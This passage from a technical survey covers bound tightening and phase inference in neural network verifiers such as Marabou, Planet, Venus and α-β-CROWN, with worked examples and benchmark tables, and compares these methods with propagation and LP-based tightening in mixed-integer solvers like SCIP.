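The rounds continue until the final pass changes no bound or the verifier reaches a set limit, which was ten rounds in the main experiments. The verifier then passes only the numeric bounds to the search.

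In an example from Shmuel and Katz, the property requires that the output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15. Joint constraints on two ReLUs raise it to 0.1, which is enough to prove the property even though the bound is still far below the true minimum of 12.1. Adding joint constraints for the other two unfixed neurons increases the number of constraints from 8 to 12 but doesn't change the output bounds.

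### Results by network

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries for six digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds (just under four hours) per query. They compared three ways of computing the initial bounds: DeepPoly alone, joint constraints for a few chosen neurons, and joint constraints for groups covering nearly all unfixed neurons. Marabou then ran the same search in each case, using DeepPoly to compute bounds at later states. The table gives the number of queries solved and, in brackets, the average time for those queries.

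| Network (queries) | DeepPoly | Chosen neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 (100) | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 (100) | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 (36) | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max (36) | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax (36) | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
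| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid (36) | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| All (344) | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

Choosing a few neurons solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly and 3.2 times as many as treating nearly all of them. On the first four networks, whose activations are all piecewise linear, it solved 245 queries and DeepPoly solved 174, a gain of 41%. (The paper's text gives DeepPoly's total there as 156, which doesn't match its own table.)

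The gain varies widely between networks. The 8 × 100 network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries and the bilinear network for 19, while the network with sign and max functions gained none. None of the six is a plain ReLU network, so the effect on ACAS Xu, for instance, is unknown.

The average times leave out unsolved queries, so a method that solves additional hard queries can have a higher average even if it is no slower on the rest. On the 14 × 28 network, DeepPoly averaged 16 seconds and the new method 1,321, but three extra queries that each ran close to the time limit could account for nearly all of that difference. If every unsolved query in the whole test counted as 14,100 seconds, the averages would be about 2,300 seconds for the new method and 6,300 for DeepPoly.

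DeepPoly was still faster on many easy queries. According to Shmuel and Katz, every network except the one with sigmoids had queries that both versions solved quickly and that the extra tightening only slowed down. A solver could avoid some of this delay by trying DeepPoly with a short time limit first.

Using joint constraints for nearly all neurons worked best on the bilinear network, where it solved all 36 queries but took 6,485 seconds on average. The partial method solved 29 queries there, in an average of 54 seconds. On three of the other networks, using joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved no queries within the limit.

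Three further tests by the same researchers show which parts of the method matter:

- **Without joint constraints.** The forward-backward LPs alone solved 194 queries, fewer than DeepPoly's 202. The gain therefore comes from the joint constraints, though the LP pass is needed to turn them into numeric bounds.
- **With randomly chosen neurons.** This version solved 273 queries, so even random choices solved 71 more than DeepPoly. The scores made no difference to the number solved on the three pure Leaky ReLU networks or the sigmoid network. They helped only on the other two, where the totals rose from 9 to 18 and from 10 to 29.
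- **With one round instead of ten.** This version solved 298 queries in an average of 451 seconds. The other nine rounds added only three queries and raised the average time by 37%.

The experiments did not include PRIMA, k-ReLU or MiniMIP. *Solution aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) also focuses on a few important ReLUs but makes many small MILP calls instead of generating joint constraints.

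### Before the search or during it

Marabou runs partial multi-neuron relaxation once, before the first case split. A single round can involve dozens of INVPROP calculations and several LPs per neuron, and Shmuel and Katz judged it too slow to repeat at every search state. Running it at the root also gets the most use out of each calculation, because bounds that hold there hold at every state below. Even a slow calculation can save time overall if it fixes a neuron that the search would otherwise split on thousands of times.

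The disadvantage is that the search can't combine the joint constraints with later splits. Suppose the solver has kept only the numeric bound y7 + y8 ≤ 2, and a split then implies s ≤ 0.2. The joint constraint, if kept, would give y7 + y8 ≤ 1.2. DeepPoly must again use separate lines, and if the bounds on b7 and b8 have only dropped to 1.2, the sum of those lines still allows y7 + y8 to reach 1.65.

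*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead uses joint relaxations within the search. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) give a theoretical argument for doing so in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. With the tightest joint relaxation of each layer, the worst-case number of subproblems that a search has to close to get exact bounds is never higher than with separate relaxations, and for some networks it is exponentially lower. But this result doesn't account for the time spent on each subproblem, and computing the tightest joint relaxation is impractical for a large network.

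Joint relaxations can't replace the search either. Mao and colleagues give an example in which two ReLU outputs can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1). A convex relaxation that contains the first two points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). If the remaining layers compute the sum of each output's distance from 1, the true minimum is 1, but any relaxation that treats the layers separately allows 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues also prove that the problem remains for relaxations that span several layers but only a fixed fraction of the network's depth. In the two-ReLU example, splitting on one ReLU only halves the error. With the first ReLU active, the outputs can still be (0, 1) or (2, 0), so the relaxation also contains (1, 0.5) and gives a minimum of 0.5. Splitting on the second ReLU as well makes the bound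 exact.

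## Fixing ReLU phases and deducing links between neurons

Bound tightening helps the search most when it fixes a neuron's phase. Any valid bound can do this, whether it comes from single equations, back-substitution, a linear or mixed-integer program, the output constraint or joint constraints on several ReLUs. With a = y − b as before, any one of the bounds in the middle column is enough:

| Phase | Bounds that fix it | What the ReLU becomes |
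|---|---|---|
| Active | l(b) ≥ 0, l(y) > 0 or u(a) = 0 | y = b, a = 0 |
| Inactive | u(b) ≤ 0, u(y) = 0 or l(a) > 0 | y = 0, a = −b |

A lower bound on y or a fixes the phase only if it is strictly positive, because both variables are at least 0 in either phase. The two phases agree at b = 0, so the solver can treat a neuron as active when l = 0 and as inactive when u = 0 without losing a solution.

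One neuron's phase can also force another's, so a single case split may settle several neurons.

### Effect on the tableau

Before the search, the solver can use a neuron's fixed phase to shrink the problem. In either phase, two of the three variables b, y and a become redundant, along with the equation a = y − b. The ACAS Xu encoding has 910 variables and 605 equations, so fixing 100 of its 300 neurons could leave 710 variables and 505 equations. The solver must keep the bound b ≥ 0 or b ≤ 0 unless the remaining constraints imply it. When Marabou's preprocessor merges or removes variables, it keeps a map from the old variables to the new ones so that Marabou can report a counterexample in the original query's variables.

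During the search, a phase may hold only below the current split, so merging variables would make backtracking difficult. Marabou 2.0 therefore keeps the equations unchanged and changes only bounds. For a constraint y = max(x1, x2), it introduces two nonnegative variables, y − x1 and y − x2, and fixes a phase by setting the upper bound of one of them to 0. A ReLU is the maximum of b and 0, so y can serve as the second variable and only a = y − b is new.

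Representing phases as bounds cuts simplex time by more than half. Wu and colleagues report that it also greatly reduces memory use, because the solver no longer saves a copy of the tableau at every split.

In the running example with z ≥ 1.1 and only the starting bounds, fixing neuron 1 to its active phase adds the bounds b1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≤ 0. After the earlier pivot on z, the tableau contains the row a1 = z − y2 − x, and a1 is 1.1, which violates its new upper bound. Further pivots can lead to x = 1, y1 = 1, y2 = 0.1, z = 1.1 and a1 = 0. These values satisfy every linear constraint but violate the second ReLU, because b2 = −1 requires y2 = 0. If the solver can use the fact that neuron 2 is inactive whenever neuron 1 is active, it can also set y2 ≤ 0. Then z = y1 = x ≤ 1, which contradicts z ≥ 1.1, so the branch closes without another split.

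The solver also no longer splits on fixed neurons. One of Marabou's splitting heuristics, from Wu and colleagues, takes the first 5% of unfixed ReLUs in layer order and picks the one whose interval is closest to symmetric around zero. Fixing neurons in early layers brings later ones into that 5%.

### When one phase forces another

In the running example, b1 = x and b2 = −x, so b1 + b2 = 0. The four combinations of phases allow these inputs:

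| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| inactive | active | −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0 |
| active | active | x = 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 |

The first two combinations already cover x = 0, so the solver can ignore the other two. Splitting on neuron 1 then also fixes neuron 2, so the tree has two leaves instead of up to four.

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) calls such a link a dependency. Each link rules out a quarter of the 2^n phase combinations of n unfixed neurons, and several links together can rule out far more. Suppose ten neurons have pre-activations x − 0.1, x − 0.2, ..., x − 1, with x between 0 and 2. If one of them is active, so are all those with lower thresholds, so only 11 of the 1,024 combinations remain.

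Neurons can share inputs without having any such link. For example, the earlier pre-activations s + t and s − t, with s and t between −1 and 1, allow all four combinations of phases. A joint constraint lowered the bound on the sum of those two outputs from 3 to 2, but links between phases cannot tighten that bound because the two neurons have none.

### Trying a phase and propagating it

The simplest way to find links is to assume a phase temporarily and see what follows, which mixed-integer solvers call probing:

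1. Assume that neuron i is active and propagate the new bounds.
2. For every neuron j that this fixes, record a link from "i active" to j's phase.
3. If the bounds contradict each other, fix neuron i as inactive.
4. Restore the old bounds and do the same for the inactive phase.

If neuron j ends up in the same phase in both trials, the solver can fix that phase for the whole query. In the running example, the two trials find both links. The trial with b1 ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 0 and then b2 ≤ 0, and the trial with b1 ≤ 0 gives x ≤ 0 and then b2 ≥ 0.

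Each trial tests one neuron against all the others at once, so the number of trials grows linearly with the number of neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, 600 forward passes would take at most about 16 million multiplications. Marabou's iterative propagation also tries phases, but it calls the full solver and uses the result only to fix the phase of the neuron it is testing.

Propagating bounds through one row at a time misses many links between neurons in the same layer. Consider two neurons with pre-activations s + t − 0.5 and s + t + 0.5. If the first is active, the second is at least 1 and must be active too. But the row rule shows only that s and t are each at least −0.5, which gives the second neuron a lower bound of −0.5.

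### Comparing two neurons directly

To find links within a layer, Botoeva and colleagues compute the range of each neuron's pre-activation at the points where the other's is zero. For two unfixed neurons, the signs of these ranges can establish a link:

| b2 where b1 = 0 | b1 where b2 = 0 | Link |
|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 1 active → 2 inactive |
| positive | positive | 1 inactive → 2 active |
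| positive | negative | 1 active → 2 active |
| negative | positive | 1 inactive → 2 inactive |

In the example with s + t, the second pre-activation is 1 where the first is 0, and the first is −1 where the second is 0. The third row of the table therefore gives the link that propagation missed.

These tests require strict signs, so they do not apply to the running example, where b1 and b2 are zero at the same input. Allowing zero would be unsound, because all four rows would then apply and two of the links would be false. A safer test bounds a weighted sum. If b2 + λb1 ≤ 0 for some λ ≥ 0, then b1 ≥ 0 implies b2 ≤ 0. In the running example, the sum is exactly 0 when λ = 1, so this link holds. The sum is also at least 0, so b1 ≤ 0 implies b2 ≥ 0, which is the other link.

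Between consecutive layers, the test is simpler. If a neuron is inactive, its output is 0 and its term disappears from every sum in the next layer. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, one output lies between 0 and 2, another lies between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer takes the first minus the second as its input, which therefore ranges from −1 to 2. If the second neuron is inactive, the range becomes 0 to 2, so the neuron in the next layer is active. (It is inactive in the caption of their figure, but active according to their calculation.) This test finds no links when a neuron is assumed active, because its output can still be anywhere from 0 to its upper bound.

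Botoeva and colleagues also state that links between consecutive layers imply all links between layers further apart. This can fail when the layer in between has no unfixed neurons. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron has pre-activation x and output y, and the neurons in the next two layers have pre-activations y + 1 and (y + 1) − 1.5. The middle neuron is always active, so the tests for pairs of unfixed neurons find no links. But if the first neuron is inactive, the last pre-activation is −0.5, so the last neuron is inactive too. A trial phase finds this link in one forward pass.

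A linear program (LP) can test pairs of neurons more thoroughly. The solver adds the constraints for one combination of the two neurons' phases to the relaxed network, and if the LP has no solution, that combination is impossible. The LP can also include the output constraint and earlier splits. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network form 44,850 pairs, so testing all four combinations for each pair would take 179,400 LPs.

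### Phase inference in Planet

Planet avoids testing all pairs by looking only for consequences of the phases chosen so far. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes how a SAT solver (a program for true-or-false formulas) chooses the phases and an LP solver checks whether the relaxed network allows them. After each choice, Planet propagates bounds through the network and passes any newly implied phases to the SAT solver. This takes time linear in the size of the network. Planet calls the LP solver only when it can infer no more phases this way.

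Ehlers's example has two ReLUs that feed a max-pooling node, which outputs the larger of its inputs. The first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.5, and the second's lies between 0.1 and 2. The second is always active because its output is always positive. If the SAT solver sets the first to inactive, the maximum must come from the second. Inference also works backward from the node's output. If the maximum has to lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and the first ReLU is inactive, the second must be active.

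Planet also uses the LPs to deduce links between neurons. When the chosen phases are feasible, it minimizes the total output of the unfixed ReLUs. If the minimum is positive, at least one of these ReLUs must be active. In the running example with z ≥ 0.9, the minimum of y1 + y2 is 0.9, so the two neurons cannot both be inactive.

When the chosen phases are infeasible, Planet searches for a small subset that is already infeasible. It allows each phase constraint to be violated and minimizes a weighted sum of the violations. It then enforces the constraint with the largest violation and repeats until the LP has no solution, at which point the enforced constraints form the infeasible subset.

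On 500 collision-avoidance queries, Planet was faster than the general-purpose solver Yices, even when Ehlers gave Yices the same linear relaxation. Gurobi with that relaxation was slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Ehlers did not test Planet without phase inference, and Planet spent most of its time on LPs, so its speed is little evidence of how much phase inference helped.

### Storing links as clauses

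A solver can store a link between neurons as a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. For example, "if neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive" becomes "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive". Once all but one of the conditions are false, the solver can deduce that the remaining one is true. This step, called unit propagation, takes very little computation. The same clause also lets the solver deduce that neuron 1 is inactive if neuron 2 is active.

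Clauses can cover more than two neurons. When a search state is UNSAT, the solver can record a clause that rules out its combination of phases. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), both Planet and Reluplex use such conflicts to prune the search. Short clauses are more useful, because a clause learned after 20 splits fixes a phase only once the solver has made 19 matching choices.

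PICID, which Isac and colleagues built on Marabou, shortens its clauses without solving more LPs. The simplex engine derives a contradiction from a weighted sum of equations and the bounds of the variables in that sum. PICID traces each bound back to the splits it depends on and includes only those splits in the clause. It does this for both conflicts and deduced phases, and also writes a proof.

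On UNSAT queries that both tools solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes the same kind of proof. On ACAS Xu, it raised the number of UNSAT queries solved from 82 to 95. On SAT queries, the speed ratio ranged from 0.66 to 2.9, so learning clauses sometimes slowed the solver. PICID does not use back-substitution, and these tests did not include Marabou's default mode, which does.

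Elsaleh and colleagues keep clauses from one Marabou query for use in the next. This is sound if the new query has the same network and only narrows the allowed inputs or the bad outputs. They tested it on three tasks that need many related queries:

- **Finding the largest safe perturbation of a digit image.** The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
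- **Verifying a spacecraft docking controller by splitting the input region.** The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.
- **Finding a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classification.** The average set shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels.

In the digit task, the solver stored an average of 107 conflict clauses per image, but these closed a branch or fixed a phase only about eight times. Even so, each use can remove a large part of the search tree if it comes early.

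### Storing links as linear cuts

A linear cut can tighten bounds before the solver has fixed enough phases for a clause to have any effect. The cut uses the mixed-integer encoding's variable δ, which is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

| Link | Cut |
|---|---|
| 1 active → 2 inactive | δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 |
| 1 inactive → 2 active | δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1 |
| 1 active → 2 active | δ1 ≤ δ2 |
| 1 inactive → 2 inactive | δ2 ≤ δ1 |

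In the running example, the encoding includes y1 ≤ δ1 and y2 ≤ 0.2δ2. On their own, these give z ≤ 1.2. Adding the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 lowers the bound to 1, even if δ1 and δ2 are fractional. This refutes z ≥ 1.1 before any split.

Some links hold only in one branch of the search tree. Suppose y1 and y3 lie between 0 and 1 and feed neuron 4, whose pre-activation is y1 + y3 − 0.5. If neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 4 can still be active, because y3 can be 1. But if neuron 3 is also inactive, the pre-activation is −0.5 and neuron 4 must be inactive. The solver can write this as the cut δ4 ≤ δ1 + δ3, which is valid in every branch but has no effect when neuron 3 is active. Botoeva and colleagues add a term like δ3 for every phase the solver has already chosen, so cuts found deep in the tree can be long.

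The verifier Venus searches for links while Gurobi solves the MILP. Few links exist at the start, when most neurons are unfixed. Venus therefore recomputes the bounds under the current phase choices, finds the links that hold under those choices, and adds them as cuts.

The ablation test used 100 images and a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The average times cover only images that every version solved. "Ideal cuts" are a different kind of constraint, which tightens the relaxation of a single ReLU.

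| Version | Images solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MILP | 98 | 38.2 |
| Links within layers | 98 | 33.0 |
| Links between layers | 99 | 30.1 |
| Both types of link | 98 | 25.8 |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 36.0 |
| All methods, including input splitting | 100 | 26.5 |

Using both types of link cut Venus's average time by about a third but did not increase the number of images it solved. The MILP with ideal cuts was only slightly faster on most images but solved the two that the plain MILP missed. Botoeva and colleagues turned off the link analysis on ACAS Xu, so Venus's good results there come from its other methods.

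### BICCOS: cuts from closed branches

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive cuts from branches that the search has already closed. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α-β-CROWN and runs on a graphics processor. If a branch is UNSAT, BICCOS excludes its combination of phases with the cut

Σ δ over its active neurons − Σ δ over its inactive neurons ≤ (number of active neurons) − 1

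For a branch with neurons 1 and 3 inactive, the cut is −δ1 − δ3 ≤ −1, or δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1. But this cut is useless in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch has neuron 1 or neuron 3 active and so already satisfies it.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut:

1. Score each split in the closed branch by how much it improved the output bound.
2. Remove some of the lowest-scoring splits, but keep any that the bound calculation currently relies on.
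3. Compute the bound again with the remaining splits.
4. If the branch is still UNSAT, store the shorter cut and repeat. If not, stop.

If neuron 3 being inactive is enough on its own to make the branch above UNSAT, the cut becomes δ3 ≥ 1. This fixes neuron 3 as active everywhere, including in the branch where neuron 1 is active.

BICCOS explores shallow branches first, because they produce shorter cuts. It can also start several small trees with different splits, since a cut from one tree may be useful in another. After a short time, it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. The bound calculation gives each cut an adjustable weight, much as INVPROP does with the output constraint. A cut can therefore tighten bounds even in branches where none of its neurons have a fixed phase.

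The table gives the number of properties that α-β-CROWN proved with BICCOS, with general-purpose cuts from a MILP solver, and without cuts.

| Benchmark | No cuts | MILP solver's cuts | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (2022) | 70 | 69 | 72 |
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 26 |

The gains are modest but consistent. BICCOS helps on the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, where the MILP solver is too slow to supply useful cuts. On the smaller OVAL22 networks, most of the improvement comes from the MILP solver's cuts. BICCOS proved 22 properties without them, and with both types of cut it proved the 26 in the table.

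An ablation test suggests that starting several trees adds little. Doing so raised the share of images proved safe from 52% to 52.5% on one CIFAR-10 network but lowered the share of properties proved on the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark from 62.5% to 61.5%. On that CIFAR-10 network, BICCOS with a single tree visited an average of about 9,800 subproblems, compared with 18,100 without cuts. Zhou and colleagues report that on hard queries, shortening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total and starting several trees takes another 2 to 10 seconds. On easy queries, the added time can exceed the time saved.

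### Too many pairs, too few lasting links

The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. Venus tests only pairs within a layer or in consecutive layers, but the number of these pairs still grows with the square of the layer width. Each cut also makes the LPs larger. Botoeva and colleagues got the best times when they ran the analysis only about once per 4,000 to 7,000 calls from Gurobi.

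Wide layers also make links between consecutive layers rare, because each neuron contributes only a small part of the next sum. Suppose 50 outputs between 0 and 1 feed a neuron with weights of 0.1 and a bias of −2. Its pre-activation ranges from −2 to 3. Making one of the 50 inactive lowers the upper bound only to 2.9, and 30 would have to be inactive to force the next neuron's phase. The resulting clause would contain 31 neurons, so the solver could rarely use it outside the branch where the clause was found.

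## Bound tightening in constraint programming and mixed-integer solvers

General-purpose solvers for constraint programs and mixed-integer programs also tighten bounds, often on problems with many thousands of constraints that have no particular structure. Many of the techniques they use to avoid useless deductions would also work on verification queries.

### Updating only what has changed

*Constraint Integer Programming* (Achterberg, 2007) describes SCIP, a solver for mixed-integer and related problems. SCIP's rules for linear constraints follow techniques that Savelsbergh published in 1994. The rules give the same bounds as the row rule, but SCIP stores each constraint's minimum and maximum activity, the smallest and largest values its weighted sum can take within the current bounds, so it does not have to recalculate each sum from scratch.

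In the running example with the query z ≥ 0.9, the output equation can be written as y1 + y2 − z = 0. Interval propagation gives y1 ≤ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.2, so the maximum activity is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. To bound y1, the solver subtracts y1's contribution of 1, which leaves a maximum of −0.7 for the other terms. Since the sum must be 0, y1 is at least 0.7. If the solver later deduces y2 = 0, it lowers the stored maximum by 0.2, to 0.1, and the same subtraction gives y1 ≥ 0.9.

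When a variable's bound changes, an event handler updates the activities of every constraint that contains the variable and marks those constraints for another check. SCIP skips the unmarked constraints. It counts infinite bounds separately and treats an activity as infinite until its count reaches zero.

Updating activities instead of recalculating them can avoid many multiplications after a case split. Suppose a split changes one bound on the output of a neuron in an ACAS Xu network. That output appears in the equations of the 50 neurons in the next layer, so the solver updates 50 activities with one multiplication each. Recalculating the activities of all the network's equations would take about 26,000 multiplications. The solver must still check the 50 marked equations for new bounds, and it marks more equations if it finds any.

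This design suits the original equations better than a simplex tableau. A pivot changes the coefficients in a row, so the stored activities become wrong even if no bound has changed. The solver would have to recalculate the activities of every row that contains the variable the pivot replaces, and there may be many such rows.

A solver could compromise by adding a few combined constraints in advance. *Impact of domain reduction techniques in polynomial optimization* (2024) mentions a proposal by Belotti to propagate bounds through combinations of constraints as well as the original ones. In the earlier network with pre-activations v + w and v − w, adding the two equations cancels w, just as pivoting did. The combined equation would stay the same throughout the search, so the solver could store its activities too.

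SCIP has faster procedures for special types of constraints. One type requires at least one of several 0-or-1 variables to be 1, which makes it equivalent to a clause. For each such constraint, SCIP watches only two unfixed variables and ignores changes to the rest. If one of the two becomes 0, SCIP looks for another unfixed variable to watch. If there is none, the other watched variable must be 1. A solver could therefore ignore most phase changes in a clause with 31 neurons, like the one at the end of the previous section. It also wouldn't need to update the watched pair when the search backtracks.

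### Rounding that fixes phases

In a mixed-integer program, the solver can round bounds on integer variables. This lets ordinary linear constraints do the work of the ReLU rules. With z ≥ 0.9 and the 0-or-1 phase variables δ1 and δ2 from the mixed-integer encoding, propagation runs as follows:

1. The output equation gives y1 ≥ 0.7.
2. The constraint y1 ≤ δ1 gives δ1 ≥ 0.7, which rounds up to 1, so neuron 1 is active.
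3. It follows that x ≥ 0.7 and b2 ≤ −0.7.
4. The constraint y2 ≤ b2 + 1 − δ2 gives δ2 ≤ 0.3, which rounds down to 0, so neuron 2 is inactive.
5. The constraint y2 ≤ 0.2δ2 gives y2 = 0, and the output equation then gives y1 ≥ 0.9.

To avoid long chains of tiny changes, SCIP ignores some of the new bounds it finds. Achterberg's rule accepts a change to a finite bound only if it exceeds 0.05 and also exceeds 5% of the interval's width or of the old bound's absolute value, whichever is smaller. For the earlier query r ≥ 4.1, this rule accepts the steps of 0.1 that lead to a contradiction, but for r ≥ 4.001 it rejects the steps of 0.001, so the solver has to branch.

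Like the tolerances discussed earlier, this rule could prevent a verifier from fixing a neuron's phase. It would reject raising a pre-activation's lower bound from −0.04 to 0.005, although the new bound proves the neuron active.

### How much propagation helps

Achterberg measured how propagation affected running time on ten sets of mixed-integer problems. By default, SCIP applied the general rule for linear constraints only at every fifth level of the search tree, because it had seemed too slow to use everywhere. The table shows how the running time changed when SCIP did no propagation during the search, and when it applied the linear rule at every node.

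| Test set | No propagation | Linear rule at every node |
|---|---|---|
| alu | +222% | −36% |
| enlight | +104% | −42% |
| fc | +42% | +3% |
| fctp | −7% | 0% |
| All ten sets | +17% | −6% |

The time spent applying the linear rule was mostly not a problem. The alu problems most resemble UNSAT queries, because they have no solution and their objective functions are artificial. Turning propagation off on these problems more than tripled the running time and nearly quadrupled the number of search nodes. However, none of the test problems contains a neural network, and the equations in a wide network have far more terms than many constraints in mixed-integer problems.

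### Two LPs for every variable

Propagation may fail to detect that a set of linear inequalities has no solution, as *Using Constraint Propagation to Bound Linear Programs* notes. Solvers can get tighter bounds from optimization-based bound tightening, the general form of the per-neuron LPs in verifiers. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) describes this method for a problem with variables x_1 to x_n and linear constraints l ≤ Ax ≤ u. For every i, the solver minimizes and maximizes x_i subject to all the constraints and current bounds, and keeps any bound that is tighter than the current one.

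This takes 2n LPs that differ only in their objectives, so a solver can process them as a batch. It can also reduce the work in several other ways.

**Skipping LPs.** If a known point satisfies all the constraints and has x_i at its current upper bound, maximizing x_i can't lower that bound. In the running example without an output constraint, there are six variables (x, b1, b2, y1, y2 and z) and so 12 LPs. Evaluating the network at three inputs rules out 11 of them:

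| Input | Bounds that this point reaches |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | upper bounds of x, b1 and y1, lower bounds of b2 and y2 |
| x = −0.2 | lower bounds of x, b1 and y1, upper bounds of b2 and y2 |
| x = 0 | lower bound of z |

Only the LP that maximizes z remains, and it lowers the bound from 1.2 to 1.

If the LPs include the output constraint, network evaluations can't rule out any of them, because an evaluation that satisfied the constraint would already be a counterexample. The solution of one LP can still rule out others, since it satisfies the relaxed constraints. SCIP does this filtering by default (Weltge and Mueller, *prop_obbt.c*, the source file for this method). It can also solve extra LPs just to rule out others, but that option is off by default.

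Warm-starting the simplex method, which verifiers can do for the per-neuron LPs, helps most when the next optimum is close to the last one. A solver can therefore save time by choosing the next variable based on where the last LP ended, instead of following a fixed order.

When an LP solver finds an optimum, it also finds a dual solution, which is a set of weights on the constraints that proves the optimum. In *Learning and Propagating Lagrangian Variable Bounds for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*, Gleixner and Weltge use these weights to build a linear inequality that bounds one variable in terms of others. SCIP learns these inequalities at the root, and propagating them throughout the search tree takes very little computation. In their experiments, this reduced the number of search nodes and the running time.

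In the running example, minimizing x subject to z ≥ 0.9 gives x ≥ 0.85, and the weights behind this bound give the inequality

x ≥ 1.5z − 0.5

If a later step raises the lower bound on z to 0.95, the inequality gives x ≥ 0.925 with one multiplication and one subtraction. Solving a new LP could give the exact bound, 0.95, because both neurons are now fixed and their relaxations are exact. The stored inequality still uses the looser relaxations from the root.

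Such an inequality also shows which bounds a deduction depends on. A comment in SCIP's source code suggests, as future work, using this information to explain conflicts. PICID, the Marabou-based solver from the previous section, already traces bounds this way to shorten its clauses.

### Bounds from reduced costs

A single LP can also tighten the bounds of many variables. In an optimal simplex solution, each non-basic variable has a reduced cost, which is the rate at which the objective changes as the variable moves away from its bound. If the solver already has a feasible solution to the original problem, it only needs to search for better ones, which limits how far each non-basic variable can move.

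For a minimization problem, let c be the value of the best known solution and L the LP's minimum. A variable x_j at its lower bound l_j with a positive reduced cost d_j then satisfies

x_j ≤ l_j + (c − L)/d_j

For maximization, the signs reverse. In the running example, the upper lines of the triangles give z ≤ (0.8x + 0.4)/1.2, so the LP's maximum is 1, at x = 1. Lowering x reduces this limit at a rate of 0.8/1.2, or 2/3. z can stay at 0.9 or more only if x falls by at most 0.1/(2/3) = 0.15, so x ≥ 0.85. INVPROP found the same bound by gradient ascent, with a best weight of 1.5, the reciprocal of 2/3.

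Reduced costs can also fix phases. Suppose the LP's maximum output is 1, the query requires at least 0.9, and a phase variable δ is at 0 with a reduced cost of 0.3 in absolute value. Setting δ to 1 would limit the output to 0.7, so the neuron must be inactive.

SCIP stores the reduced costs from the root LP and reuses them whenever it finds a better solution. According to Achterberg, turning this off made SCIP 2% faster overall, so reusing them had little benefit on the problems tested. SCIP also propagates the requirement to improve on the best solution as an ordinary linear constraint. Turning that off increased the total time by only 1% overall, but by 40% on the fc problems.

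### Probing

Probing, used in the previous section to find links between neurons, can also tighten bounds. Every solution belongs to one of the two trials, so for each variable the looser of the two resulting bounds is valid for the whole problem.

In the running example without an output constraint, the two phases of neuron 1 give z ≤ 1 and z ≤ 0.2, as in the earlier case split. The looser bound, z ≤ 1, is exact. The solver derives it without solving an LP and uses it to refute the query z ≥ 1.1 at the root.

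Probing still depends on how well the solver propagates within each trial. For the earlier sum max(0, s + t) + max(0, s − t), probing leaves the interval bound at 4, because assuming a phase for either neuron doesn't narrow the interval of s or t.

SCIP probes during presolving, before the search starts. Each probed variable needs two rounds of propagation, and any resulting bounds hold throughout the tree.

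### How solvers limit the work

Most solvers restrict optimization-based tightening, since solving 2n LPs can take longer than the search they are meant to shorten. SCIP uses it only at the root by default (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023, *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8*). Weltge and Mueller limit total simplex iterations to ten times the number the root LP took, and require a minimum improvement of 0.001 for a new bound.

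SCIP also runs faster methods first. It gives LP-based tightening a very low priority and postpones it if other methods have just found a tighter bound. Those methods may be able to use the new bound immediately, and any LPs that SCIP solves later will start from tighter intervals.

FICO's *GLOBALPRESOLVEOBBT*, a setting in the commercial solver Xpress, gives users direct control over the amount of work:

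| Level | Variables that Xpress tightens |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | a small subset, about the square root of the total number |
| 2 | a larger portion, with limited effort relative to the whole solve |
| 3 | all |

The total includes auxiliary variables that the solver adds. For a problem with 910 variables, the size of the ACAS Xu encoding, level 1 would cover about 30 variables and need up to 60 LPs, while level 3 could need 1,820 LPs. By default, Xpress sets the effort level automatically. Gurobi's *OBBT* parameter also has levels from 0 to 3, and its automatic default uses what the documentation calls a "rather moderate setting".

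These limits are designed for general problems. Some neurons in a network matter more than others, so a square-root rule helps only if the solver picks the right ones. Shmuel and Katz's results in Marabou suggest that a small selection can be enough, though they selected neurons for joint constraints rather than for individual LPs.

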